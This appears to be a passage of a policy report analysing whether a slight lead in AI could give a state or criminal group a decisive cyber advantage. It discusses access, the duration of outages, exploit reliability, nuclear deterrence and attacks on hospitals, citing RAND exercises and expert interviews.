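*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, secrecy rules complicate the work, and few people have the skill to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. AISI's December test supports this view, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over a hardened network in less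 than a day.

However, having AI at all would save much more time than having slightly better AI. Suppose that preparing an attack takes six months, of which four are expert work and two go on getting approval and agreeing the timing with the army. A model that does the expert work ten times as fast cuts the total to 2.4 months. A model that is twice as fast again cuts it to 2.2 months, a further saving of about six days. (These figures are invented.)

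Automation may also make attacks easier to detect. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that state hackers who rely on AI can work faster but are more likely to get caught, so a "cyber Pearl Harbor" is probably no more likely than before. Maschmeyer (2026) also expects AI to favour defence, because it is good at detection and poor at deception. AISI's tests can't show whether AI-driven attacks would be detected, because nobody was watching for intruders.

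CNAS thinks AI could favour attackers instead. The best results increasingly require a lot of computing, and an attacker can concentrate its spending on one target while a defender has to protect everything. For example, Anthropic spent under $20,000 searching OpenBSD for vulnerabilities. At that rate, searching 5,000 programs as thoroughly might cost up to $100 million, which a large government could afford but a hospital couldn't.

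### Getting into the systems that matter

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. One argument that it favours attackers is that they need only one success, while one that it favours defenders is that an attacker has to get past every defence. Both can be true because attackers have different aims. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any given organisation. If it is willing to attack any of 50 hospitals, it has a 99.5% chance of getting into at least one. Its chance is 10% if it needs the one network that controls a rival's missiles, and one in 100,000 if it needs five particular networks at once.

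Getting into a particular network can also take a long time. Just Security cites the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying the security-clearance files of millions of people. An attacker that starts looking for a way in when a war begins may find one too late.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, explains how a short lead could overcome this problem. In an interview recorded in July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he calls the advantage of moving first "significant but perishable". A country that gets the better AI first can repair its own software before anyone attacks it. It can also plant exploits in its rival's systems and use them to deter the rival from attacking. If the rival doesn't find them, the country keeps its access even after the rival's model catches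 up.

But a rival that has caught up can search its own networks for the exploits the attacker planted. If it finds and removes a tenth of the remaining exploits each month, 50 fall to about 14 after a year. Using the exploits as a threat is also difficult, because the attacker may have to reveal some of its access to be believed, and that helps the rival remove that access.

Danzig expects AI to change the contest over software, not end it, and he does not claim that the first mover wins outright. He mainly argues that the US Department of Defense should act faster. Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog list 48 propositions about cyber conflict, which Lohn uses to consider what AI might change. The list includes "superiority is fleeting" and also describes cyber capabilities as likely first-strike weapons. If an advantage will soon disappear, its holder has a reason to use it early, so a short lead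 can make a conflict more likely without deciding its outcome.

### Making the damage last

Lohn writes that many researchers argue the effects of cyberattacks have been small and reversible, but he adds that this may understate the value of long-term spying. Disabled computers can usually work again once someone restores the data and fixes the security flaw.

An attacker could keep a system down for longer by using its exploits one after another. Suppose each exploit disables a port for four days before the defender recovers and fixes the flaw. An attacker with ten exploits can keep the port closed for 40 days, and one with twelve can keep it closed for 48. Having 20% more exploits therefore adds eight days. The extra days could win the attacker the conflict if the defender runs out of an essential supply on day 45, but not if the defender can hold out for three months or learns to recover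 faster.

The attacker could also send soldiers while the systems are down. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers what a country could do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses broadly for anything from today's models to systems far more capable than people. He thinks disabling a rival's military communications would have only a temporary effect. But he accepts that a country's conventional forces could gain a great deal in the short run if it could do this while finding and removing every exploit in its own systems.

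A cyber advantage could most plausibly decide a conflict between states by disabling a rival's communications while an army seizes territory. If the army needs three days, the outage doesn't have to last a month. However, Fearon doesn't know whether such a one-sided capability is realistic, and it would require much more than finding somewhat more flaws than the rival. Defenders can also prepare by setting up backup communications.

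### Being confident enough to strike

A government planning a surprise attack can test an exploit on a copy of the target's software, but it can't test the whole attack on the real target. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this point in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The real network may have a recent update or an extra defence that the copy lacks.

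Suppose an attack works only if 50 exploits all succeed at the same time. If each is 98% reliable and they succeed or fail independently, the attack works 36% of the time. At 99% reliability, it works 61% of the time. A slightly better model could therefore help a great deal, as in the argument about long attacks.

But the attacker has to know how reliable its exploits are before depending on them. To be 95% confident that an exploit fails less than 1% of the time, it would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure. Those tests would only measure how the exploit performs against a copy of the target. If all 50 exploits share a mistaken assumption about the real target, they could all fail together.

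Fearon adds that widespread hacking could make both sides less confident in their own equipment. A general who suspects that the enemy has hacked the army's computers can't be sure that a complicated operation will go as planned. Fearon thinks war could become slightly less likely if both sides have this doubt.

### Retaliation and nuclear weapons

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told the US Senate that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely disables the victim's ability to retaliate in kind (Washington Times, 2025). Even if such a strike worked, the victim might still have missiles, aircraft and nuclear weapons.

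A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive for it to strike back, an ability specialists call a second-strike capability. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to remove it. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry orders to them, or build missile defences that stop them. They think hacking could be most useful against the networks, because even leaders in deep bunkers have to communicate with their forces.

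Fearon doubts that this would work against a well-prepared state. Much of the equipment that controls nuclear weapons already has no connection to outside networks, and a worried government could disconnect more of it. It could also protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Because the networks would be down only temporarily, the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

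Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes. If 95% is the chance that the whole strike succeeds, the attacker accepts a one in 20 risk of nuclear retaliation. If it is the chance of destroying each weapon, the risk is much higher. The table shows the chance that no weapon survives, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | None of 10 survives | None of 100 survives |
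|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A small gain in reliability makes a large difference to the chance of complete success. But an attacker with 99.9% reliability against each of 100 weapons still has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine would probably make victory meaningless.

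The defender can also make the task harder with cheap measures, such as using decoys and camouflage and moving its mobile launchers more often. None of these requires an equally good AI model. An attacker would have to be sure that it had overcome them all.

North Korea shows how far nuclear weapons can offset other disadvantages. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy by comparison, but Fearon argues that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has also been unable to force it to stop developing them. In his view, a conflict between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares enough to run the greater risk. A slight lead in AI does little to change what such a conflict depends on.

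### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a nuclear lead of about 49 months over the Soviet Union, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. That is seven times as long as the longest lead counted as slight in this report. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons during that time, but it kept its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

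Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American restraint. Leaders at the time didn't think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The US arsenal was also small for most of the period. The monopoly therefore doesn't prove that such a lead could never be decisive, because a government with more bombs and less restraint might have tried to impose its terms.

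These limits apply somewhat differently to software. Copying an exploit costs almost nothing, although each copy works only on targets with the same flaw. Leaders might also feel freer to shut down a power grid than to bomb a city. But the United States, Russia and China can now all retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an attacker with better AI would face a danger the United States did not face in 1948.

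Winter-Levy accepts that very fast AI progress could leave a state temporarily vulnerable. If AI improves a rival's ability to find hidden weapons faster than the state can protect them, deterrence could weaken. The state might not notice, because better analysis of existing satellite images requires no visible construction. But the attacker would also need time to test the new system, change its plans and train people to use it. With leads lasting only months, it could lose its advantage before it was ready.

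### Acting on the belief that a lead is decisive

An AI lead can cause a conflict even if it isn't large enough to decide the outcome. Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that governments act on their beliefs about a rival's AI. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may attack while it still can.

RAND has run exercises in which people play senior American officials in imagined AI crises. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have achieved it already (Girven, RAND newsletter). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. These were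 simulations, but they suggest that belief in a decisive lead can affect policy before anyone knows whether the belief is true.

An attacker might hope to avoid retaliation by hiding its identity. In another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the response depended on who participants thought was behind the attack. Anonymity can protect a government that only wants to cause damage or steal secrets, but it is much less useful to one that wants to impose an outcome, because that government has to make its demands known.

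### Companies, hospitals and unpatched networks

The conditions for a decisive advantage are very hard to meet against a nuclear power but much easier to meet against a hospital. If criminals lock a hospital's records and it can't treat patients, it may have little choice but to pay.

| | Nuclear-armed state | Hospital or small company |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Particular, closely guarded systems | Any organisation with a weak point |
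| Duration | Long enough to force a concession or seize territory | Often a few days |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Possibly a war | The attacker tries another target |
| Retaliation | Up to nuclear war | Little, if the attackers are criminals in a country that protects them |

The attacker may not need an advanced model or even an unknown flaw. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded because a remote login page didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Older models can also exploit flaws that organisations have been slow to patch. An attack's success depends on the gap between the attacker's abilities and the target's defences, and a few months' difference between the best models hardly affects that gap.

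AI also increases the number of people who can carry out such attacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, after comparing AI agents with humans. They think future tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Without such defenders, the results are better evidence of the danger to a small company with no security staff than to a military network.

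A government could try to exploit this weakness by attacking hundreds of a rival's hospitals and water companies at once. Lohn notes that state and local authorities manage much of America's critical infrastructure, and that its systems are numerous, complex and varied, which makes it hard to defend them all well. But the variety also makes it harder to disable them all with a few exploits. Even if the attack succeeded, the victim's armed forces could retaliate, so being able to overcome each hospital's defences might not give the attacker a decisive advantage over the country.
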